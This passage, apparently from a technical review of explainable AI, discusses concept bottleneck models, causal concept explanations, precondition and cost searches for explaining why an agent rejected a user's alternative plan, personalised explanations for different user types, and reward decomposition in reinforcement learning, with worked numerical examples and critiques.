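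They keep the network up to its second-to-last layer and compute a vector c for each concept from 50 pairs of pictures, in the same way as for TCAV. Projecting a picture's activations onto the vector for concept i gives the amount of that concept in the picture:

aᵢ = (f(x) · cᵢ) / ‖cᵢ‖²

They then fit a linear classifier that sees only these amounts:

score for class k = Σᵢ wₖᵢ aᵢ + bₖ

A penalty during fitting drives many of the weights w to zero, so that each class depends on few concepts.

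If a picture has activations (2, 1) and the vector for "striped" is again (0.8, 0.6), the amount of "striped" is 2.2. With a weight of 1.5 for zebras, stripes add 3.3 to the zebra score. With a weight of −0.5 for horses, they subtract 1.1 from the horse score. Stripes therefore account for 4.4 points of the zebra's lead over the horse. This kind of explanation covers a single decision, gives the size of each contribution, and can show why the network classified the picture as a zebra and not a horse.

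Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied the method to six datasets, with these results:

| Dataset | Measure | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts plus remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday classes) | Accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 everyday classes) | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff (objects in scenes) | Mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
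| CUB (200 bird species) | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | Area under the ROC curve | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | Area under the ROC curve | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The paper describes the concepts-only classifier as comparable to the original on every dataset except CIFAR-100. This is generous, since the classifier lost 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and fell from 0.821 to 0.736 on ISIC. Its result on HAM10000 is impressive, however, because it had only eight concepts. It associated blue-whitish veils and irregular streaks with malignant lesions, and regular streaks with benign ones, as dermatologists do.

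The weights describe the new classifier, and they explain the original network's decisions only as far as the two work alike. On CIFAR-100, the original classifies 70.1 per cent of the pictures correctly and the new classifier 52.0 per cent, so they must give different answers for at least 18.1 per cent of them. For those pictures, the weights explain a decision that the original didn't make. Even when the two give the same label, the original may have reached it differently. LIME's surrogates have the same weakness, but LIME fits a new surrogate around each input, while the new classifier has to fit all inputs at once.

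An organisation can avoid the mismatch by letting the new classifier make the decisions. The explanation is then no longer post hoc, but the organisation has to accept any loss of accuracy. People can also edit the new classifier. If a user notices that snow has a large weight in predicting "wolf", a developer can remove that weight without retraining the network.

The last column of the table shows a hybrid that recovers most of the lost accuracy. It adds a second linear classifier that works directly on the activations and makes up for what the concepts miss. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that this classifier changed the answer mainly when the concepts led to a wrong one, and they warn that it may dominate when the list of concepts is too short. For pictures where the second classifier changes the answer, the concepts can't explain the hybrid's choice.

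A larger vocabulary can also improve accuracy. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues used CLIP to turn 527 concepts from ConceptNet into vectors, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.520 to 0.600. They consider CLIP less reliable for specialised terms such as "blue-whitish veil". *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a variant that extracts the concepts from the network's own representation and summarises them with multimodal language models. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that even random projections can be nearly as accurate, so high accuracy does not show that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

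Researchers disagree somewhat about whether to add concepts after training at all. *Concept Bottleneck Models* recommends training with concepts from the start if developers know which ones practitioners will use, because linear classifiers fitted afterwards detected the concepts less accurately. Crabbé and van der Schaar object that developers often don't know in advance which concepts matter for a task. Both arguments seem right for the cases they describe, but neither training method helps a user who wants to understand a network already in use.

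### Changing one concept and asking again

TCAV and bottleneck weights can both credit a concept with the effect of something that often appears with it. When Schmalwasser and colleagues tested GoogLeNet's "ladybug" class, the concept "striped" scored high in later layers. They suspect this was because many photographs of ladybugs contain blades of grass.

To measure how a concept influenced a decision, one can change the concept in the picture, keep everything else the same, and run the classifier again. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) describes how to do this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and can generate a picture from a code and a concept label. To explain one decision, the method encodes the picture, flips the label and generates a counterpart. If the original picture x has the concept and the counterpart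 x′ doesn't, the effect of the concept is the classifier's score for x minus its score for x′.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, add a causal model of the concepts, because changing one thing about a person usually changes others. Someone who was older would be more likely to have grey hair and glasses. Their framework therefore has three parts: the classifier, a generator that turns concepts into pictures, and a model of how the concepts affect one another. It produces sentences of the form "the decision would have been B with probability p if the concept had been different". The number p is the probability of sufficiency,

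p = P(output would be B if we set the concept to its new value | this picture, output A)

"Setting" a concept means changing it from outside, together with whatever it causes, while its own causes stay as they were.

They demonstrated the framework on CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing glasses". One of their classifiers classed people as young or old. For one woman it had classed as young, the generator produced four older versions of her photograph, one for each combination of grey hair and glasses. The classifier classed her as young only in the version with neither. So the probability that she would have been classed as old, had she been old, is the probability that ageing would have given her grey hair or glasses. Under their causal model, this is 0.121. If the concepts were independent, it would be zero, because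 ageing would not change her hair or give her glasses.

Averaging over many pictures gives a result for a group. Among people classed as young who didn't have grey hair, giving them grey hair changed the decision with a probability of 0.318. The probability was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. Adding glasses almost never changed the decision (0.002). These numbers are easier to use than a TCAV score because they describe changes in the decision itself. The first one, for example, means that grey hair alone would have changed about a third of these decisions.

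Counterfactual explanations also depend on the direction of the change. A second classifier classified people as attractive or unattractive. Among young people it had classified as unattractive, adding a smile changed the decision with a probability of 0.242 for women and 0.181 for men. Removing a smile changed it with a probability of 0.000 for women and 0.009 for men. The explanation "the decision would have been different if the person had not been smiling" is therefore false for almost everyone in this group who was smiling, although smiling clearly affects the classifier's decisions.

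Bjøru and colleagues computed TCAV scores for the same classifier. "Arched eyebrows" had the highest score, 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men, but the probability that arching the eyebrows was enough to change the decision was only 0.034 and 0.003, respectively. They suggest that TCAV picked up the influence of correlated concepts. That is plausible, but the two results don't contradict each other. If arched eyebrows slightly raise the classifier's score for "attractive" in nearly every picture, the TCAV score will be close to 1 even if they almost never change the decision to "attractive".

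The causal answers depend on the quality of the generator and the causal model. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that their generated pictures with grey hair were poorer, which may have contributed to the changed decisions. The generator also represented age only as young or old, so it could make a person near the boundary look slightly younger or older while changing something else. For the causal model, they combined correlations in the data with a language model's answers about which concepts cause which. One of the resulting arrows runs from gender to smiling, which they concede is debatable. Users who doubt such arrows can still ask what the classifier would do if only the hair changed, which requires a good generator but no causal model of ageing.

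Rahman and colleagues measured how well a generator can change one concept without changing others. They trained a diffusion model (a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise) with a control for each of seven signs that dermatologists look for in skin lesions. Turning up the control for pigmentation raised the melanoma scores of all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset, by an average of 3.12, which multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23. It also raised the scores of all six classifiers trained on another dataset.

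But when a separate network assessed the generated pictures, the pigmentation control raised the reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and the reading for blue-whitish veil by 7.2. Three of the seven controls affected another concept more strongly than their own. Rahman and colleagues therefore attribute the change in the melanoma score to everything the control alters in the picture. "This lesion would have looked less dangerous with less pigmentation" would be too specific, since the change in the veil may have caused much of the change in the score.

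## Explaining why the system rejected the user's alternative plan

A user who asks "why not walk left?" is proposing a different plan, because changing one action also changes the situations that follow. Sreedharan and colleagues answer by running the user's plan in the agent's model of the task. If the plan fails, they look for a missing precondition. If it works but its total cost is too high, they look for the concepts that raised the cost.

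### The agent's model and the foil

The model consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a cost function C. Taking action a in state s leads to state T(s, a) and has cost C(s, a). If the action fails, T(s, a) is ⊥, a dead end that stands for every kind of failure. The agent starts in an initial state I and has to reach one of several goal states. The user doesn't have to be able to read this model. For example, in the Montezuma's Revenge experiments, a state was the contents of the game's memory.

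The agent's plan π and the user's foil π_f are both sequences of actions. The system can reject the foil because one of its actions leads to ⊥, because it ends without reaching a goal, or because it costs more than the plan:

C(I, π_f) > C(I, π)

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the system could switch to the foil if it is at least as good as the plan. For foils that end without reaching a goal, they add an imaginary last action that works only in goal states. An unmet precondition of that action, such as holding the key, then explains why the foil fails.

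Developers have to decide what counts as a failure. In Montezuma's Revenge, Sreedharan and colleagues counted an action as a failure if it killed the player, led to a fatal fall or left the player where they were. The game lets the player walk into the skull, so "moving left fails here" means that the player would die. A user could wrongly take it to mean that the controls would not respond.

To explain the foil, the system has to describe parts of this model in the user's concepts. Sreedharan and colleagues define a local symbolic approximation for this purpose. It is a second model in which each state is just the set of concepts present, and it has to agree with the original model within some region of states. Writing c(s) for the concepts present in state s, the two models agree if

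- applying action a to c(s) gives c(T(s, a)), the concepts present in the original model's next state
- a costs the same in both models
- the goal in the second model is the set of concepts that all goal states in the region share.

Such an approximation always exists if the region and the set of actions are finite. But the proof uses a separate concept for every state, and "this is state 4,817" would mean nothing to a user. The proof doesn't show whether the user's own vocabulary is rich enough, so the system has to check that for each foil.

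Restricting the model to a region keeps the explanations short. Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable* that a player who has a sword can get past the skull, so the full precondition for moving left is "not next to the skull, or has a sword". But the player can't get a sword on the first screen, so "not next to the skull" is enough there. They don't discuss the drawback that a user who applies the shorter rule on a later screen will be wrong. An explanation could avoid this by adding "on this screen".

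The "or" in the full rule is also awkward for the method, which treats an action's preconditions as a list of concepts that must all be present. Sreedharan and colleagues show that any logical condition fits this format if the system can build compound concepts, so that "not next to the skull, or has a sword" becomes a single item on the list. The system can build these without more work from the user, but there are a great many of them. Ten concepts and their negations can form 59,048 different "or" statements, counting single concepts and excluding statements that contain both a concept and its negation. In the experiments, Sreedharan and colleagues added only the negations.

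### Searching for the missing precondition

When a foil is invalid, the system takes the first action that fails and looks for one concept that the action requires but that is absent at that point. It never builds the whole approximation.

1. List every concept that is absent in the state where the foil fails. These are the candidates.
2. Sample a nearby state and try the failed action there. If it fails again, move on to another sample.
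3. If the action works, strike out every candidate that is absent in that state, since the action evidently doesn't need it.
4. Stop when the number of samples reaches a limit, and report a surviving candidate. If no candidate survives, signal that the vocabulary is insufficient.

The system finds nearby states by taking a limited number of random actions from a state in its own plan or the user's alternative. It ignores samples where the action fails, because the failure could have another cause, such as a wall.

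Suppose that a user's vocabulary for the first screen contains four concepts, "skull on the left", "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "on the lowest platform", along with their negations. The foil fails when the player walks left on the lowest platform with the skull directly to the left. Four candidates are absent in that state, one for each concept, because either a concept or its negation is always absent. Two samples in which walking left works could then settle the matter:

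| Candidate | Sample 1: on the top platform | Sample 2: on the lowest platform, with the skull on the right |
|---|---|---|
| No skull on the left | Present | Present |
| On a ladder | Absent, struck out | – |
| Holding the key | Absent, struck out | – |
| Not on the lowest platform | Present | Absent, struck out |

"No skull on the left" remains on the list, so the system reports that moving left failed because this precondition was false. If the user had never mentioned skulls, the second sample would have emptied the list, and the system would have signalled that it needed more concepts.

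Earlier programs for learning planning models also struck out concepts in this way, but they assumed that the vocabulary was complete. Sreedharan and colleagues drop that assumption, so an empty list indicates that the vocabulary lacks the right concept. However, the list may not be empty even when that concept is missing. Suppose that the vocabulary lacks the true precondition but includes an irrelevant concept that is present in 99 per cent of states. The chance that all of 100 independent samples contain this concept is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The system would then report it as the reason, and the user could not tell that the right concept was missing from the vocabulary.

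### How confident the system should be

Sreedharan and colleagues worry that explanations in the user's own concepts could easily confirm what the user already believes. They therefore calculate a probability for each explanation. Let P be the current probability that a concept is a precondition of the failed action, and let q be the share of all sampled states in which the concept is present. If the classifiers never make mistakes, then each time the action works and the concept is present,

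new P = P / (P + q · (1 − P))

This is Bayes' rule. A true precondition is certain to be present when the action works, while an irrelevant concept is present with probability q. If P starts at one half, then after n supporting samples it has risen to

P = 1 / (1 + qⁿ)

For a concept present in 20 per cent of states, the first supporting sample raises P to 0.83 and the second to 0.96, because an irrelevant concept this rare is unlikely to appear twice in a row by chance. For a concept present in 99 per cent of states, each supporting sample raises P only slightly, and it takes about 293 of them to reach 0.95.

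The starting value matters most when there are few samples. A starting value of 0.5 is high if only one of ten candidates is likely to be the answer. With a starting value of 0.1, the concept present in 20 per cent of states reaches only 0.74 after two samples.

The update has to change when classifiers make mistakes. Let r be the probability that the classifier reports a concept that is present, and f the probability that it reports one that is absent. A true precondition gets reported with probability r whenever the action works, and an irrelevant concept with probability rq + f(1 − q). The update is easiest to follow in terms of the odds, P / (1 − P). If the classifier reports the concept, the odds are multiplied by

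r / (rq + f(1 − q))

and if it doesn't, they are multiplied by

(1 − r) / ((1 − r)q + (1 − f)(1 − q))

With a perfect classifier, r is 1 and f is 0, so the second factor is zero and a single absence rules out the concept, as in the simple search.

Classifier mistakes are especially harmful for common concepts. Suppose that r = 0.99 and f = 0.01 for the concept that is present in 99 per cent of states. Each report of the concept multiplies the odds by 1.01, while each failure to report it multiplies them by about 0.505, so one miss cancels the evidence from about 69 reports. Because the classifier misses a true precondition in one of every 100 samples on average, reaching a probability of 0.95 takes nearly 1,000 samples on average, compared with 293 if the classifier made no mistakes.

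In the experiments, the search had up to 500 samples for each foil from Montezuma's Revenge. It found the intended precondition every time, but with very different confidence:

| Foil | Missing precondition | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Move right instead of jumping right (screen 1) | Not on the rope | About 0.50 |
| Walk left over the edge instead of using the ladder (screen 1) | Not on the left ledge | About 0.50 |
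| Walk left instead of jumping over the skull (screen 1) | No skull on the left | About 0.50 |
| Move down instead of waiting (screen 4) | The way down is clear of the crab | 0.86 |

The figure for the first three foils, 0.5044, is their mean. The paper's main text gives 0.511 as the lowest confidence for any foil, which can't be right if that mean is correct, but the difference is too small to matter.

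Sreedharan and colleagues explain that the three preconditions on the first screen were common concepts. The reported frequencies of the original concepts ranged from 0.05 to 20.6 per cent of states, so their negations must have held in at least 79.4 per cent. The skull is nearly always absent from the left and the rope from the player's hands, so observing this again when the player can walk left is weak evidence that the move requires it. If the search started from a probability of one half, hundreds of samples hardly changed it. The crab concept isn't a negation and was presumably rarer. With a perfect classifier, two supporting samples would have raised the probability of a concept in the reported range above 0.86, so misclassifications or a shortage of states in which moving down works may have limited the crab concept's probability.

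The low confidence figures are awkward because Sreedharan and colleagues want the system to give only explanations whose confidence is above some threshold. A threshold of 0.6 would have suppressed three correct explanations, including the one about the skull. An irrelevant concept that is present in 99 per cent of states would pass that threshold, with a confidence of 0.73, if 100 samples with a perfect classifier did not rule it out.

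However, the confidence of 0.50 is probably too low. On the foil with the lowest confidence, the search had eliminated every other candidate after about 100 samples. If the vocabulary contains the missing precondition and the search eliminates only wrong candidates, the one remaining concept must be correct. The formula doesn't account for this because it scores each concept separately. A better calculation would start from the probability that the vocabulary contains the missing precondition, then raise the probability of the remaining concepts as the search eliminates others.

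Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that a developer could choose the threshold by weighing the benefit of a correct explanation against the harm of a wrong one, including the loss of trust. If a wrong explanation did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the system should give an explanation only when its confidence is above 0.8. This works only if the confidence figures are accurate probabilities. The four foils from one game and three from Sokoban are too few to show whether explanations with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time.

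### Showing that the alternative costs more

A foil that works but costs too much, such as attacking the skull, has no failed action to explain. Sreedharan and colleagues use an abstract cost function, which gives the least that an action can cost when certain concepts are present:

C_abs({c₁, …, cₖ}, a) = the minimum of C(s, a) over all states s in which c₁, …, cₖ are present

Suppose that attacking with a skull on the left costs 500, 520 or 700, depending on other details of the state. The function returns 500, the lowest of these, so the system can tell the user that the attack costs at least 500 without describing the other details.

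If the minimum costs of the foil's steps add up to more than the plan's total cost, the foil must cost more than the plan, whatever its exact cost. So the system looks for a set of concepts for each step of the foil, using as few concepts as possible, that makes the sum of the minimum costs exceed the plan's total.

It does this with a greedy search, which makes the best choice at each step and doesn't revise it later. The search follows the foil through the model, and at each step it picks the one concept whose presence guarantees the highest minimum cost, as estimated from sampled states. If these minimum costs add up to more than the plan's cost, the search stops and reports them. Otherwise it starts again with up to two concepts per step, then three, and so on. If the total is still too low when every concept is available, the system reports that the vocabulary is insufficient.

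In the skull example, the first round is enough because the agent's plan costs 20 and the concept "skull on the left" alone guarantees that the attack costs at least 500. In Sokoban, the difference can build up over several steps. If a foil contains three pushes from pink cells, each costing at least 10, the pushes cost at least 30 in total. If the agent's own plan costs 25, the explanation has to mention all three pushes.

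The search may not find the shortest explanation, though Sreedharan and colleagues found it good enough for the foils they tried. They estimate that its running time grows in proportion to the number of concepts, the length of the foil and the number of samples. This seems too optimistic if an explanation needs several concepts per step, because the search then has to consider combinations. The 64 candidates for the pink-cell variant of Sokoban form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. The problem didn't arise in the experiments because one concept was enough to explain the higher cost of a push in both cost foils.

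Sampling can also make the foil look worse than it is. The lowest cost in a sample can easily exceed the true minimum but can't fall below it, so the estimated minimum tends to be too high. The error is likely to be largest for unusual combinations of concepts. If only one sampled state contains a combination, its estimated minimum cost is just the cost in that state. Starting with one concept per step helps, because a single concept usually occurs in more sampled states than a combination does.

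A minimum cost can also be correct and still mislead. If every attack in the game cost 500, it would be true that attacking beside a skull costs at least 500, but the skull would have nothing to do with it. The confidence calculation guards against this. Let p be the share of all sampled attacks that cost at least k. With a perfect classifier, each sample in which the concept is present and the attack costs at least k changes the probability P that the minimum cost holds to

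new P = P / (P + p · (1 − P))

If every attack is expensive, p is 1 and P never rises above its starting value. If one attack in ten is expensive, three supporting samples raise P from 0.5 to 0.999.

For Sokoban, the system reached an average confidence of 0.9996 in the variant with the switch and 0.998 in the one with pink cells, using up to 750 samples for each search. High confidence is easy to reach here, since 11 supporting samples would give 0.9995 even if half of all pushes were high-cost. The difference from the skull's 0.50 therefore reflects how common the evidence was, and doesn't mean that the system explains costs better than failures.

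### What the method assumes

Both probability formulas rest on assumptions about irrelevant concepts. The first is that these concepts are as common in states where the action works as in other states. The second is that an action has a high cost just as often when an irrelevant concept is present as in general. Sreedharan and colleagues tested both assumptions in Sokoban by sampling 10,000 episodes.

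The first assumption held well in the variant with the switch. The largest difference in frequency was 0.018, for whether the cell above was empty, and the average was below 0.005 for every action. But small differences matter for very common concepts. Suppose that an irrelevant concept is present in 99 per cent of all states and 99.5 per cent of those where the action works. After 293 supporting samples, the formula gives a confidence of 0.95. But the concept would be present in all 293 samples about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if the assumption were exactly true.

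The second assumption was less accurate. The share of expensive pushes differed from the overall share by 0.04 to 0.05 on average when particular concepts were present, and by up to 0.11. The test left out the concepts related to pink cells because they were all closely correlated with standing on one. Leaving them out is reasonable when testing irrelevant concepts, but it leaves the effect of overlap between concepts untested.

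The experiments also treated the participants' overlapping concepts as independent. Sreedharan and colleagues' general formula avoids this by replacing q with the probability that a concept is present given the other concepts in the state. If "box beside the wall" nearly always accompanies "box in the corner", seeing both would count as little more evidence than seeing one. A developer could estimate these probabilities once and reuse them for every question, but estimating them for dozens of concepts would take far more data. The calculation also treats each sample as independent evidence, although neighbouring steps of a random walk often show almost the same scene.

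The remaining assumptions concern the task. Sreedharan and colleagues describe how they would relax each of them, but they didn't test these proposals.

In their experiments, an action always has the same result in the same state. If chance played a part, they would run the foil many times and use the same searches to explain its worst run, its best run or its most likely ones. The choice of run matters a lot because almost any foil fails in the worst case if the environment is risky enough. The agent's own plan might fail too, so a fair comparison would have to judge both by the same standard.

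The system also needs a model it can sample from, such as a neural network that predicts the next state, a simulator or a table. Sreedharan and Kambhampati would even accept a collection of the agent's past experiences, but the system could then try the user's foil only if the agent had done similar things in similar situations. In the experiments, the simulator was the game itself, so its predictions were always correct. The explanations also assume that the agent makes sound decisions based on its model.

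Some concepts depend on more than the current state. A user might care whether the player has already visited a room, or might be unable to see something that the agent can. In such cases, Sreedharan and colleagues would train the classifier on the sequence of states and actions so far. The searches would also have to track this history.

Users may also think in larger actions than the ones the agent chooses. For example, a robot chooses joint angles, but its user thinks of picking up a cup. The system could learn to recognise "picking up" from labelled demonstrations, much as it learns concepts, and then look for the preconditions of the whole movement.

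Both searches explain only what is wrong with the foil. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the agent explain what is right about its own plan by demonstrating it, reporting its total cost and naming the concepts present at each step. A few participants in their study wanted something similar, such as a list of the actions that would have worked in the state where the foil failed.

### Fitting the explanation to the type of user

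The two searches do not account for what the user already knows. If two preconditions are missing, the system reports the one with the higher probability, even if the user already knew about it. In model reconciliation, the system explains the agent's plan by correcting the user's mistaken beliefs about the task until the plan makes sense to them. Sreedharan and colleagues describe their method as a special case of this approach in which the user starts with no beliefs about the task.

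*Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) adapts model reconciliation to different types of user. Its main example is a robot that rescues disaster victims while a human supervisor watches. One type of supervisor believes refuelling is a waste and puddles can break the robot. Another sees no use in picking up a first-aid kit and thinks the robot should avoid fences. Telling every supervisor everything would correct all these beliefs, but it would overwhelm people with facts they already know.

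The system begins with a fixed set of messages, such as "the robot gets a reward of 1 for picking up the first-aid kit". It asks a group of observers whether certain messages would make particular steps of the robot's behaviour understandable to them. From the answers, it works out for each observer the smallest set of messages that would make all the steps understandable. Observers who need similar messages form a type.

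The system isn't told how many types of observer there are, so it tries every possible number of groups and counts how often two observers in the same group disagree about the same step after the same messages. As the number of groups grows, disagreements fall quickly while the groups still mix different types, then level off. The system chooses the number at which they level off and trains a decision tree for each type to predict which steps its members will understand.

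When a new user arrives, the system doesn't know their type. It shows them the robot's behaviour one step at a time, and the user marks each step as expected or unexpected. After each round of answers, the system updates its belief b(t) that the user is of type t:

new b(t) = b(t) · Π P(lᵢ | step i, messages so far, type t) / Z

Here lᵢ is the user's answer for step i, the product is over all steps shown so far, and Z makes the beliefs add up to 1. Suppose the system considers two types of user equally likely, and only one of them would be surprised to see the robot pick up the first-aid kit. If the system's predictions for this step are 99 per cent reliable and the user is surprised, its belief in that type rises from 0.5 to 0.99. So it can be useful to briefly delay an explanation and see how the user reacts.

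The system decides what to say and when by weighing the downside of each message against the downside of leaving the user puzzled. This decision problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices when something relevant is hidden, here the user's type. Exact solutions take too long to compute, so Soni and colleagues compared three approximate ones.

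They first tested the system on simulated users. In the rescue task, with messages and puzzling steps weighted equally, a program given each user's type from the start had an average cost of 1.73. The average was 0.93 higher for the two best approximations and 12.06 higher for a system that treated all users as one type. In a second task, where a robot moves through four rooms, the system found the correct number of types except when there were four. It then grouped two of the types together because both found all of the robot's steps understandable. This did no harm, since neither needed an explanation.

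Soni and colleagues then compared personalised explanations with explanations that would satisfy every type at once. They assigned 40 participants to types by giving each of them the corresponding mistaken description of the task:

| Average per participant | Explanations for every type | Personalised explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to evaluate the robot | 120.5 seconds | 100.9 seconds | 0.04 |
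| Steps still unexpected at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
| Quiz score (out of 4) | 2.60 | 3.45 | 0.024 |

Personalised explanations did better on all three measures. People remembered more after being told less, which is encouraging, although the quiz covered only the facts that their own type needed. The study shows that personalisation helps when users fall into known types, but not that real users do, because the researchers gave the participants their mistaken beliefs a few minutes earlier. They also trained the system on about 1,000 answers from each of three simulated observers per type, and few real observers would answer that many questions.

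Soni and colleagues wrote the messages in advance, so this work doesn't extend the precondition search. But the two could be combined fairly naturally, with the search finding the missing preconditions and the system using a model of the user's type to pick the one this user doesn't know. A newcomer to Montezuma's Revenge would be told that the skull is deadly, while a regular player who knows that might be told that there is no sword on this screen.

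### Later work

Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, address the case where the shared vocabulary lacks a concept that the user needs. Their system, PRESCA, learns the concept from the user and saves effort by using causal links to concepts it already knows. They tested it in Minecraft as a way for users to tell an agent what they prefer. PRESCA could also help after a system signals that its vocabulary is insufficient, but the user would first have to work out which concept is missing, because PRESCA doesn't suggest one.

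*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) describes a way to find out what an agent can do and express it in the user's concepts. It combines recordings of the agent's behaviour with queries to the agent, and it works even if the user's vocabulary is imprecise. A list of capabilities covers more than an explanation of why the agent rejected one alternative plan, so it would suit a user who wants to know what an agent can do before asking it for anything.

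*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) answers the same kind of question as Sreedharan and colleagues without using concepts, so nobody has to collect a vocabulary first. It trains a model that runs backwards to generate a situation in which the agent would have chosen the user's action. For the skull, this might be a picture of the same platform with no skull on it. In a study with human participants, such situations made it easier to identify what in the environment had caused the agent to fail. However, the user has to spot how the generated situation differs from the original, which is easy if only the skull has gone but could be hard if several things have changed.

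Recent surveys suggest that this area is still small. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and notes that counterfactual explanations are under-represented among them. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers have done very little to apply model reconciliation to agents that learn from rewards. Sreedharan co-wrote this overview, which lists the 2020 version of the foil method but no extension of it.

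It also appears that no study published in 2025 or 2026 has tested the precondition and cost searches on a larger task, or on a model that an agent learned itself. The evidence for them still comes from seven foils that the researchers chose by playing two games themselves. A learned model would be a harder test because its predictions can be wrong. If it predicted that the player could sometimes walk through the skull unharmed, the search would sample those false successes and reject the true precondition, even with perfect classifiers.

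## Explaining behaviour by goals, rewards and consequences

A missing precondition can explain why the agent in Montezuma's Revenge didn't walk left, but not why it went down to the skull. It went there because that route leads to the key. Explaining an action this way requires looking ahead to its results.

Most methods for doing this come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A reward is a number that the designer attaches to an event, such as 1 for picking up a key. Many of these agents learn to estimate a Q-value for each action:

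Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for taking action a in state s, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of the following steps. E is the average over what could happen if the agent follows its policy from then on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that decides by Q-values takes the action with the highest one. If jumping has a Q-value of 7 and waiting has one of 4, the agent will jump, but the user can't tell from these totals what makes jumping better.

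### Why a reward is not the same as a goal

An agent's reward is not necessarily its goal, but *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as the same to test whether people recognise an agent's goal from an explanation. This is convenient because the experimenters know which reward they used.

To say that the agent is trying to get the key is to claim more than that the designer rewarded it for getting the key. The reward shaped the agent during training, and the trained agent can run without it. In everyday speech, having a goal implies continuing to pursue it when circumstances change. If the key was always in the same place during training, an agent that had learned to go to the key would have collected exactly the same reward as one that had learned to go to that place. Only moving the key would show which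 of the two the agent had learned.

An agent may not use its estimate of future reward to choose actions. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* that some agents, such as deep Q-networks (DQNs), choose actions directly from this estimate, while other training methods, such as PPO, use it only to help train the policy. An explanation based on this estimate therefore describes the basis for a DQN's action, but for an agent trained with PPO it describes a prediction that the policy may not follow.

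### Splitting the expected reward into named parts

Designers often add several rewards together. An agent for the video game Dota 2, for example, learned from the sum of more than ten, including rewards for kills, deaths and net worth. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the agent the parts separately and have it learn a Q-value for each part c. The agent still chooses by the total:

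Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, they subtract the Q-values part by part. The following numbers are invented for an agent that can either jump over the skull or wait for it to move away:

| Part of the reward | Jump | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the key | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| Time used | −2 | −5 | +3 |
| Collecting jewels | 3 | 2 | +1 |
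| Dying | −6 | −1 | −5 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | +3 |

The table shows that jumping is more dangerous and that the agent jumps anyway. With ten or more parts, such a table would be hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues select the parts that matter most:

1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. Here the total is 5.
2. Take its advantages from the largest down until they outweigh the disadvantages. The key and the time saved add up to 7, so the jewels can be left out.
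3. Find the fewest disadvantages that would outweigh the selected advantages if the smallest of these were missing. Without the time saved, only the 4 points for the key would remain, and the risk of dying outweighs them.

The explanation could then be "Jumping gets the key sooner and saves time, which together outweigh the higher risk of dying."

This is only correct if the agent has learned the parts correctly. In an earlier method called HRA, each part learns as if the agent would always do what is best for that part. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried HRA in a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. When the agent was directly below the treasure, it kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. The reason was visible in the parts. Taking the treasure ends the episode, so the Q-value for gold was higher for any other action, as if the agent would fetch the gold afterwards.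 The Q-value for treasure was learned as if the agent would still take the treasure. The total for walking into the wall therefore included both rewards, even though the agent never collected them.

Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by making all parts assume the same next action. After each step, they move Q_c(s, a) towards

r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward just received for part c, s′ is the next state, and a⁺ is the action with the highest total Q-value there. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in the grid world the parts that a simple network learned came very close to the correct values.

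In Lunar Lander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. The game also gives shaping rewards, which guide the agent while it learns, for behaviour such as keeping the craft stable, approaching the landing pad and avoiding high speed. When the agent was near the ground and preferred firing the main engine to doing nothing, the method selected the rewards for speed and distance from the pad. The researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most there, but the rewards for landing and crashing hardly influenced the agent's decisions.

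"It fires the engine to avoid a crash" would have sounded plausible, since the designer wanted a safe landing, but it would have misdescribed the numbers behind the choice. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, only their method can show this. That seems too strong, because a developer could also train agents with particular rewards removed and compare them, though more slowly.

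The designer has to name the parts of the reward before training, so the method isn't strictly post hoc. For an existing agent, a developer could keep the policy fixed and learn the Q-value of each part from new play. These Q-values would describe what the policy leads to, but they might not add up to the agent's own estimates.

An incomplete list of reward parts makes the explanation vague. If the designer had left the shaping rewards in Lunar Lander as one part, the explanation would have named "shaping", which means nothing to most users. A reward given only for winning a game can't be split into parts.

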